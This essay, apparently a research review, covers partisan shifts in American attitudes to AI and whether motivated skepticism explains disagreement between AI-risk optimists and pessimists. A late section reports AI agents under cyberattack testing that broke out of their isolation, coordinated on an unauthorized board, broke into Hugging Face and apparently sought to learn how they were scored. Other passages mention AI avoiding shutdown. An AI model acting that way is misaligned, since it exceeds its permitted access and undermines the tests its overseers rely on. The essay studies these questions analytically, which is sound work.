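One possible explanation is cultural cognition, and values do predict attitudes to AI. *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 3,524 American adults in May 2021. It adapted Kahan's scales for individualism and egalitarianism, and measured distrust of technology and general aversion to risk. All four strongly predicted attitudes to AI. According to the summary in *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), more individualistic people had more positive attitudes.

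Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, used a Pew survey of 5,255 people to sort Americans into four groups by how they saw AI's risks. They found that views of AI risk were correlated with concerns about driving safety, and took this as support for the theory that worldviews shape what people fear. But the correlation could also arise because some people worry more than others about most things, whatever their worldview.

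The reversal is a harder problem for this explanation. Values such as individualism change slowly, but between 2021 and 2026 Republicans went from being 14 points more concerned about AI than Democrats to 7 points less. If individualism made Republicans relaxed about AI in 2026, it should have done so in 2021 as well. Individualists were already more positive about AI in 2021, even though Republicans were the more concerned party, so something other than individualism must have been affecting one or both parties.

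A defender of the theory could reply that people's values stayed the same while AI came to mean something different to them. A conservative might have associated AI in 2021 with social media companies he thought were hostile to him, and in 2026 with American industry competing against China. This resembles Kahan's point that guns have a different cultural meaning in England. The reply may be true, but it doesn't explain why AI's meaning changed, and party leaders could be part of the reason.

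The 2021 survey also can't establish that values cause attitudes to AI. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues assumed that direction of influence in their statistical model, and they acknowledge that models with different assumptions could fit the same data. They also surveyed 425 students on a graduate AI course, most of whom worked in technology. The students were less individualistic than the public but much more supportive of using AI. Experience with a technology, or a career in it, may affect attitudes more than broad values do.

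British data suggest that the gap between left and right also depends on which use of AI people are asked about. Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025), in *BSA 42*, asked people in the UK about the benefits and dangers of eight uses of AI, and scored each from −3 (all concern) to +3 (all benefit). People with right-wing views were more positive than people with left-wing views about every use except driverless cars, where there was no difference. The gap was 0.8 points for deciding who qualifies for welfare and 0.7 for facial recognition by police, but only 0.1 for detecting cancer. Welfare and policing already divide left and right, so people may be reacting to these uses more than to the technology.

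The British left and right supported regulation equally. Since British voters have less reason to follow American politicians, the survey is modest evidence that left and right can differ over AI without cues from Trump. But it covers a single point in time, so it can't show whether opinion in Britain also reversed.

### Cues from party leaders

People who have not thought much about an issue may copy the position of politicians they trust. Trump has resisted slowing AI development because he thinks China would gain an advantage. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) describes how Republican leaders twice tried and failed to stop states from regulating AI, and how Trump then ordered officials to propose a national policy that would place little burden on companies. Many Democrats made opposition to data centres an important theme of the 2026 campaign.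 Voters who followed these cues would have moved in the directions Pew found.

The timing also fits, though imperfectly. Between Pew's 2024 and 2025 surveys, as Trump returned to office, concern fell by 5 points among Republicans and rose by 5 among Democrats. But Republican concern had already fallen by 4 points the year before, and it fell by only 1 point from 2025 to 2026, as Trump continued to promote AI.

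Trump's voters also disagree with him about regulation. In Politico's *Poll* (2026), only 13% of his 2024 voters wanted the federal government to stay out of regulating AI, while about three quarters wanted either strict rules or broad principles for companies. Republican politicians have also given voters mixed cues. The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump voters in red states oppose AI accelerationism* notes significant differences between Republican proposals for federal law, and many Republican candidates distanced themselves from unrestricted data centre construction before the election.

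So far, neither party has persuaded the public that it would handle AI better. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Fox News (2026) found a small Democratic lead in April, within the margin of error. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a small Republican lead in a September poll by the New York Times and Siena. Only about half of each party's supporters in the AP-NORC poll thought their own party was better on AI. People who don't trust their party on an issue seem less likely to copy its position.

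*What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) reports that Green Party supporters in Germany and Democrats in the United States were more likely than other voters to want AI systems moderated for purposes such as safety and reducing bias. It suggests that voters were following signals from party elites. But the Greens may also attract people who already wanted these protections, and a survey taken once can't separate the two explanations.

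Researchers could test whether party cues shape attitudes to AI by showing participants the same AI bill and telling a random half that Trump supports it and the other half that he opposes it. Cohen did much the same with welfare policy and the parties in Congress. If Republicans' support for the bill differed between the two groups, the cue must have caused the difference.

Several experiments on AI have come close to testing whether voters adopt a leader's policy on AI, but they have not tested it directly. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) tested loyalty by examining whether people would discount bad news about their own party. Some Americans were told about deceptive uses of AI by Democratic candidates, and others about deceptive uses by Republican candidates. In one group of 1,477 participants, who on average viewed the Republican Party far more favourably than the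 Democratic Party, 41% wanted the development of powerful AI stopped immediately. Learning about deception may have raised that figure, but it shows that these voters' views differed greatly from the position Trump later took.

Messages without a party label can also change opinions. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly gave 2,142 Americans a positive or negative account of AI's environmental effects. The positive account lowered support for regulation, which makes it plausible that party leaders could influence these views too. In another experiment, registered as *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* and scheduled to run until November 2026, participants reflect on different parts of their identity, such as their economic position, and then divide $100 between organizations that address different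 effects of AI. The results should help show whether the way people think of themselves affects what worries them about AI, but the experiment does not vary what party leaders say.

### Jobs, age and who runs the government

Democrats and Republicans might also disagree because AI affects them differently. If AI threatens office work more than manual work, and Democrats are more likely to work in offices, they have more reason to worry. From 2024 to 2026, the share of Democrats who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 58% to 75%, while the Republican share barely changed, from 70% to 68%. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), half of Democrats expected AI to harm film, music and other creative arts, compared with 36% of Republicans.

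But Pew's question was about jobs in the country as a whole, not people's own jobs. Two people with different occupations could give the same answer if they read the same forecasts. An explanation based on occupation would also have to account for why liberal Democrats became so much more concerned about AI while other Democrats did not. Liberal Democrats may do different work from other Democrats, but confirming that would require data on their jobs.

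On some questions, attitudes to AI differ more by age than by party. In Annenberg's survey from early 2026, 53% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 32% of those aged 65 or over, a gap three times the size of the party gap on the same question. In the December 2025 Fox News poll, worry about AI had risen 13 points in two years among both voters under 30 and liberals. Many people belong to both groups, so some of the apparent change among liberals may be a change among the young. A breakdown by age within each party would help separate the effects of age and party.

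Self-interest may also influence people's views on regulating AI less than their views on using it. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found that people who expected to benefit from AI were more willing to see it used, but this expectation did not drive their views on how it should be governed.

The parties may also differ because people worry more about AI when they distrust the government responsible for controlling it. In Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025), 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 33% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so. Pew collected these figures in March 2025, two months after Trump took office. In February 2026, Democrats were again more skeptical than Republicans of the US government's ability to regulate AI.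 Pew's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) describes this as a change from earlier surveys.

A Democrat who thinks the Trump administration will not restrain AI companies has a reason to be more concerned about AI than she was under a president she trusted, even if her beliefs about the technology haven't changed. If a Democrat became president and both parties' leaders kept saying what they say now about AI, this explanation predicts that Democrats would become less concerned and Republicans more concerned, while the explanation based on cues predicts no change.

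Trust in government and cues from leaders both fit the timing of the reversal better than stable values do. Both would also have pushed voters in the same direction after January 2025, so Pew's series can't show how much each contributed. Occupation remains largely untested.

### Why polls can't show motivated skepticism

Pew's surveys measure what people think about AI, while motivated skepticism concerns how people treat evidence. The surveys therefore do not show that conservative Republicans are dismissing evidence of AI's dangers because they support Trump.

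Suppose four Republicans say they are not especially concerned about AI. The first read an alarming report and looked for flaws in it because he likes Trump's policy. The second never saw the report. The third read it carefully but gave it little weight because similar predictions had failed before. The fourth is privately worried but doesn't want to agree with Democrats. Pew would record the same answer from all four, though only the first shows motivated skepticism.

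Bullock's method of paying people for correct answers would help identify the fourth man on a factual question, such as whether unemployment rose last year. Researchers can't use it to check whether someone is really more concerned than excited about AI, because only that person knows the right answer.

Almost the same share of Democrats and Republicans think AI is at least somewhat risky for society, but this agreement doesn't show that they judge evidence fairly. If both groups were too quick to dismiss reassuring studies, a poll comparing them could miss this bias because it might not create a gap between them.

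To detect motivated skepticism, researchers would have to control the evidence. They could give Democrats and Republicans the same invented study of AI and employment, randomly vary whether it finds that jobs were lost or gained, and ask participants how well the study was done. Ditto and colleagues collected matched experiments of this kind. To separate wishes from prior beliefs, researchers could use Thaler's design with a question about AI, such as how much electricity American data centres used last year.

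## AI risk optimists and pessimists

Unlike many people who answer polls about AI, the people who argue over whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe have often thought about it for years, and some have built careers on their answer. Optimists think such a catastrophe is unlikely, and pessimists think there is a serious chance of one. Earlier experiments give reason to expect motivated skepticism in both camps. But researchers have so far mostly recorded what the camps disagree about and how little they change their minds. Motivated skepticism is only one possible explanation for these findings.

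### Who finds which conclusion unwelcome

Nearly everyone would hate AI to destroy humanity, so only optimists may seem to have a motive to reject evidence that it could. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper about how to campaign on AI, suggests that people resist messages about extinction partly because they avoid thinking about death. In its test of messages on 1,063 people, existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster) was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while risks to jobs and children did best. But people may also ignore a message about extinction because they think extinction is unlikely.

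Either conclusion can also be unwelcome for more ordinary reasons. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, argues from the pessimists' side that people whose salaries, reputations and stock options depend on AI will find it hard to accept that AI is unsafe or needs regulation. He also quotes an argument that AI more capable than people could threaten their self-worth, which would give some of them a reason to reject the idea that such AI is coming.

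Pessimists can have just as much at stake. A safety researcher whose salary comes from donors worried about extinction might lose her job if the danger turned out to be small. Someone who had turned down a well-paid position at an AI company, or publicly predicted disaster, would then have to admit a serious mistake. A pessimist whose friends are mostly pessimists might also find it awkward to tell them that an optimist had convinced her.

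Some people have motives both for believing that AI is dangerous and for believing that it is safe. An executive who warns that AI could end the world invites regulation, but he also advertises his product's power. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites critics who think such warnings serve technology companies' interests. A pessimist may want to be proved right but also want to survive. Knowing where someone works is therefore not enough to tell which conclusion they would prefer.

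People in this debate attribute their opponents' views to faulty thinking. *Big bang, low bar* describes critics who say that claims about existential risk "sound closer to a religion than research". In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) sort optimists' arguments by the type of mistake they think each contains. A list of one camp's mistakes can't show which camp makes more. Having a motive also doesn't show that someone reasoned badly, since students with a motive to reject a rule did better than the others in Dawson's card-puzzle experiments.

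### Four predictions

Suppose optimists and pessimists read the same arguments about AI risk. If they behave like participants in the earlier experiments, four things should happen.

| Prediction | Support from earlier experiments |
|---|---|
| People rate an argument higher when it suits their view | Strong. Ditto and colleagues found this on average across 51 experiments. |
| They spend longer on arguments against their view | Moderate. It was clear on most issues in Edwards and Smith's first experiment, but weaker overall or absent in later ones. |
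| They repeat the same objection in different words | Weak. It comes mainly from one experiment that used one argument about the death penalty. |
| They still move somewhat toward good evidence | Strong for groups on average. Guess and Coppock found it for policy research, and Costello and colleagues for conspiracy beliefs. |

People who argue about AI risk professionally are more like Taber and Lodge's knowledgeable students than like typical voters, so they should be especially likely to spend longer on opposing arguments. The studies of AI risk described below mostly test the fourth prediction. None of them timed readers, counted repeated objections or gave both camps matched reports with opposite results.

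### Surveys of AI experts

Experts disagree widely about how likely an AI catastrophe is. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because some researchers gave much higher figures than most.

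*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 academics, industry professionals and safety researchers and found that their beliefs formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that developers could always switch them off, and that others overstated the danger. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives such as self-preservation. Even so, 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

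Those who knew less about AI safety research were less worried. Among people familiar with "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some skepticism may come from not knowing the research. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers, just as people who like technology were more likely to know about nanotechnology. The relationship was also sometimes weak. Familiarity with "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as survival, had a correlation of only −0.23 with thinking that people overstate the risks.

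The survey gives mixed support to the idea that professional interests determine people's views. Industry professionals agreed more strongly than academics that people overstate catastrophic risks, averaging 3.57 out of 5 compared with 3.27, while safety researchers averaged 1.57. But industry professionals were also the least likely of the three groups to say that safety work slows progress and wastes time, the complaint one would most expect from people protecting their business. The industry group had only about 18 people and the safety group about 10, so neither comparison is reliable. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship.

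### What podcast guests disagree about

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), a larger study, analysed arguments that people had already made in public, in interviews on the Lex Fridman Podcast, where researchers and executives often discuss AI for hours. The study first appeared in December 2025, and an extended version from September 2026 covers episodes up to March 2026.

Language models summarized what each guest had said about AI's risks and effects, then broke the guest's reasoning into conclusions and premises. Two models did each task separately, and a third compared their answers and produced the final version. The models also added premises that a guest seemed to assume but didn't state. This produced 1,943 conclusions, of which 209 concerned existential risk. The models classified 87 of these as optimistic, 106 as pessimistic and 16 as neutral.

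The models then compared each optimistic argument with each pessimistic one, leaving out pairs by the same speaker. In 82% of the 9,182 pairs on existential risk, the two conclusions contradicted each other. For these pairs, the models looked for the root disagreements, those that would remain even if the speakers settled their other differences. The table compares how often each type of premise was a root disagreement with how common it was in the arguments. The examples come from the study's comparison of Yann LeCun, an optimist, with Roman Yampolskiy, the pessimist whose papers appear above.

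| Type of premise | Example | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | A personal AI assistant will block manipulative messages from other AIs | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | AI systems will keep improving and eventually modify themselves | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual | New technologies have always led people to develop countermeasures | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative | Human extinction would be unacceptable | 16.6% | 11.1% |
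| Definitional | Controlling superintelligence for ever is like building a perpetual motion machine | about 5% | about 4% |

LeCun and Yampolskiy agree that extinction would be unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure. LeCun expects many well-behaved AI systems to keep the dangerous ones in check. Yampolskiy replies that people would have no second chance after an existential disaster.

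When the topic was the same, optimists and pessimists used a similar mix of premise types, including facts and values. Across all topics, pessimistic conclusions had slightly more supporting premises than optimistic ones (an average of 5.85 compared with 5.47). Koçak and colleagues suggest that pessimists may have felt they had to argue their case more fully.

Disagreements over jobs were also mainly about forecasts and causes. Those over AI companions seemed to depend more on values, such as whether talking to a machine can count as real friendship, but there were too few arguments to be sure.

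The method has several weaknesses. Podcast guests are not a representative sample of either camp, and most of the pairs never debated each other. About three quarters of the conclusions rested on at least one premise the guest had not stated. Two reviewers accepted without reservation 196 of 200 arguments the models had extracted, but they did not check how well the models had compared optimists with pessimists.

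The study also does not show whether wishes affect what people believe about AI. Nobody can yet check a forecast about 2100, so someone who wants AI to be safe can easily find a reassuring forecast that seems plausible. Two guests might give different forecasts because they have different evidence or because they hope for different answers, and the study would classify both as disagreements about forecasts. Koçak and colleagues say they make no claims about why speakers argue as they do.

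### Eight weeks of argument between forecasters

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 participants from the two camps in April and May 2023. The 11 "concerned" participants were all experts in relevant fields. Nine of the 11 "skeptical" participants were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, and the other two were experts.

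Participants spent eight weeks reading background material, making forecasts, and arguing online and in video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The table gives each group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100.

| | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
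| Skeptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Measured in odds, the two groups changed their views by similar proportions. The concerned group's odds fell by a quarter, from 1:3 to 1:4, and the skeptics' odds rose by about a fifth. The concerned group's change looks much larger in percentage points, at five compared with 0.02. Both groups therefore moved slightly toward each other, in line with the fourth prediction. But many participants did not attribute their change of view to the project's arguments, and there was no comparison group.

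Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why they stayed so far apart. Both groups saw about a 90% chance that AI would surpass human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But they disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people at everything, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

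Rosenberg and colleagues connect these disagreements to broader worldviews. The skeptics started from the idea that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, had often led to the extinction of others. People could reach either starting point honestly, or choose it because it supports the conclusion they want.

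Participants also looked for cruxes, questions about the near future whose answers would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* data set records what they expected to believe about catastrophe after each possible answer. One of the best cruxes was whether a respected evaluator would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. By participants' own forecasts, learning the answer to one of the top cruxes would close the gap between optimists and pessimists by only about 5% on average, or roughly one percentage point, so the two groups will still disagree in 2030 if those forecasts are right.

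The skeptics and the concerned group disagreed less about the distant future. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports that even some skeptics saw a real chance of catastrophe within the next 1,000 years. On a broader question that also covered major falls in population or well-being, the skeptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's 40%. The skeptics' low estimate for 2100 is therefore hard to explain as an inability to face the thought of an AI disaster, since they were willing to imagine one later. But a disaster centuries away does not threaten anyone's career, so the result does not rule out other motives.

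Experts' views often fail to converge when they argue, whatever the subject. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* studied scientists who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. About 34% said someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated.

### What happens when people read the arguments

Several researchers have shown people arguments about AI risk and measured whether their beliefs changed. Field gave each expert in his survey one of four passages at random. Three were warnings, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article that mentioned neither existential risk nor human-level AI.

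None of the passages had a clear effect on the experts' beliefs. Field suggests that people may be defensive or find it hard to revise their beliefs. But only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, so each passage had about 22 readers, too few to detect a modest effect. An expert who already knows an argument also has little reason to change her mind after reading a short passage about it.

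Members of the public do seem to change their views slightly in response to warnings about AI. Hoes and Gilardi ran three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and showed some of them, chosen at random, five headlines about existential risk. On average, the headlines raised people's ratings of AI's potential to cause such a disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms, such as job losses and misinformation, did not consistently fall. However, a headline contains little evidence to scrutinize, and the main results do not separate people who were already worried from those who weren't.

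*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?*, an informal set of polls by the research group AI Impacts, had less consistent results. In the main poll, participants estimated the risk before and after reading one of eleven arguments. About 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% gave the same answer. One was a dummy argument, merely that AI might contribute to making music. It did badly at raising estimates, but people rated it the third most compelling. People may therefore call an argument compelling without meaning that it supports its conclusion, which is a problem for any study that relies on such ratings.

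The argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising estimates, probably because, as a reader of the post suggested, it mentioned experts who put the risk at around 5%. Participants' own estimates averaged 24%, and the argument, though meant to alarm, reassured anyone whose estimate was above 5%. To tell whether an argument conflicts with someone's view, researchers therefore need to know how likely she thinks a catastrophe is, not just whether she calls herself worried.

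In an older experiment on the blog Slate Star Codex, *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, readers' average concern rose by half a point on a ten-point scale after they read essays on AI risk.

A live event may change people's views more than a short text does. Kestin and Soares surveyed people before and after a talk at Harvard in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, who co-wrote the book and leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the talk, and Kestin then raised counterarguments. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

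People who knew little about the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. Experts may scrutinize arguments harder, but they had probably also heard these arguments before, and hearing an argument again should not change an estimate that already takes it into account.

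If disconfirmation bias were at work, we would expect the most skeptical listeners to change their views least. Kestin and Soares found that people's initial estimates did not significantly predict who would change. This is weak evidence against the bias, because only 35 people changed their answers, people already at the top of the scale could not go higher, and few committed optimists are likely to attend a talk with that title. The study also had no comparison group, and Soares was reporting the effects of his own talk.

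### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their skill at cyberattacks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The agents had coordinated on an unauthorized message board, although the test was supposed to keep them apart. METR thought their main aim was to learn how the test would score them.

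Suppose an optimist and a pessimist read METR's report. The pessimist says that the agents pursued a goal in a way their developers had not intended, and that more capable agents will do more damage. The optimist says that OpenAI had given the agents a hacking task, that the failure was in how the company isolated them, and that engineers can learn from the mistake. Both could be reasoning well from the same facts.

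Their priors could explain why one sounds much more alarmed. Suppose the pessimist puts the probability of catastrophe at 20% and the optimist at 0.12%, the final medians in the forecasters' project. Suppose also that both think the break-in is twice as probable if AI is heading for catastrophe as if it isn't. The pessimist's estimate then rises to 33% and the optimist's to 0.24%. Both have given the break-in the same weight, but the optimist's estimate has risen by only 0.12 percentage points, so the pessimist may think he has ignored it. The optimist would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 200 to reach 20%.

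Background beliefs could also lead them to choose different likelihood ratios. Someone who sees AI as a tool may think that a badly isolated hacking test would go wrong in this way whether or not AI is dangerous in the long run, and so would give the break-in a ratio close to 1. Someone who sees AI as an agent with its own drives would expect such incidents mainly in a world where developers lose control. This is like Alice and Bob disagreeing about who is playing White.

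But neither explanation would justify changing the standard of evidence to suit the result. An optimist might dismiss the break-in because it happened in an artificial test. If he accepts equally artificial tests when they show AI systems behaving well, and has no separate reason to trust those tests more, his prior doesn't justify treating them differently. The skeptics in the forecasters' project tended to say that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would persuade them more than theory would. Breaking into a company differs from copying oneself and avoiding shutdown, so an optimist can consistently say that he is still waiting for a demonstration of the latter. His position would be harder to defend if he had said in June that a break-in like this would change his mind, then decided in August that it didn't count.

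A pessimist can make the same mistake with good news. Suppose she thinks that a test like OpenAI's would lead to a break-in 30% of the time if AI is heading for catastrophe and 15% of the time if it isn't. Those figures give the ratio of 2 used above, but they also give a ratio of 0.82 (70% divided by 85%) for a test without a break-in, which should lower her estimate from 20% to 17%. If she raises her estimate after each break-in but never lowers it after a test without one, her estimate can only rise.

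To detect either mistake, we would need to know what a person had said about earlier tests or how she had expected to react, as well as what she said about the break-in.

### Separating wishes from expectations

Thaler's experiment could be adapted to test whether wishes affect how people judge evidence about AI risk. Optimists and pessimists would guess a result they had not seen, such as how many of 100 test runs ended with an AI model trying to avoid shutdown, choosing a number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They would then rate how much they trusted a message saying that the true number was higher or lower than their guess. As in the original, their existing beliefs would therefore give them no reason to trust either message more.

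Thaler could assume which answers Democrats and Republicans preferred, but it is less obvious which answer pessimists prefer. A pessimist who puts more trust in "greater than your guess" seems to care more about being right, and one who puts more trust in "less than your guess" seems to care more about being safe. If the two wishes cancelled out, the experiment would detect neither.

Assigning people a stake at random would avoid this problem. After everyone had guessed the number, the researchers could promise half of them $20 if the true number was above their guess, and the other half $20 if it was below. Everyone would also earn a bonus for judging the source accurately. The two groups would have the same beliefs on average, so a difference in how much they trusted the source would be good evidence that wanting an answer had made people more willing to believe it.

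People care much more about their careers than about twenty dollars, so the researchers would also need participants with real stakes. They could recruit AI company employees and outside academics who gave the same estimate of the chance of catastrophe, and show them a report on a shutdown test. The report would always describe the same method, but some readers would see a reassuring result and others an alarming one. If employees marked down the alarming version more than academics did, their estimates of catastrophe could not explain the difference. Their technical knowledge still might explain it, because people don't choose their employers at random. It would therefore help to check whether the same employees also distrusted unwelcome messages in the guessing task.

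Recruiting enough experts would be hard. At the response rate in Field's survey, it would take about 9,000 invitations to get as many people as Thaler had in his main analysis.
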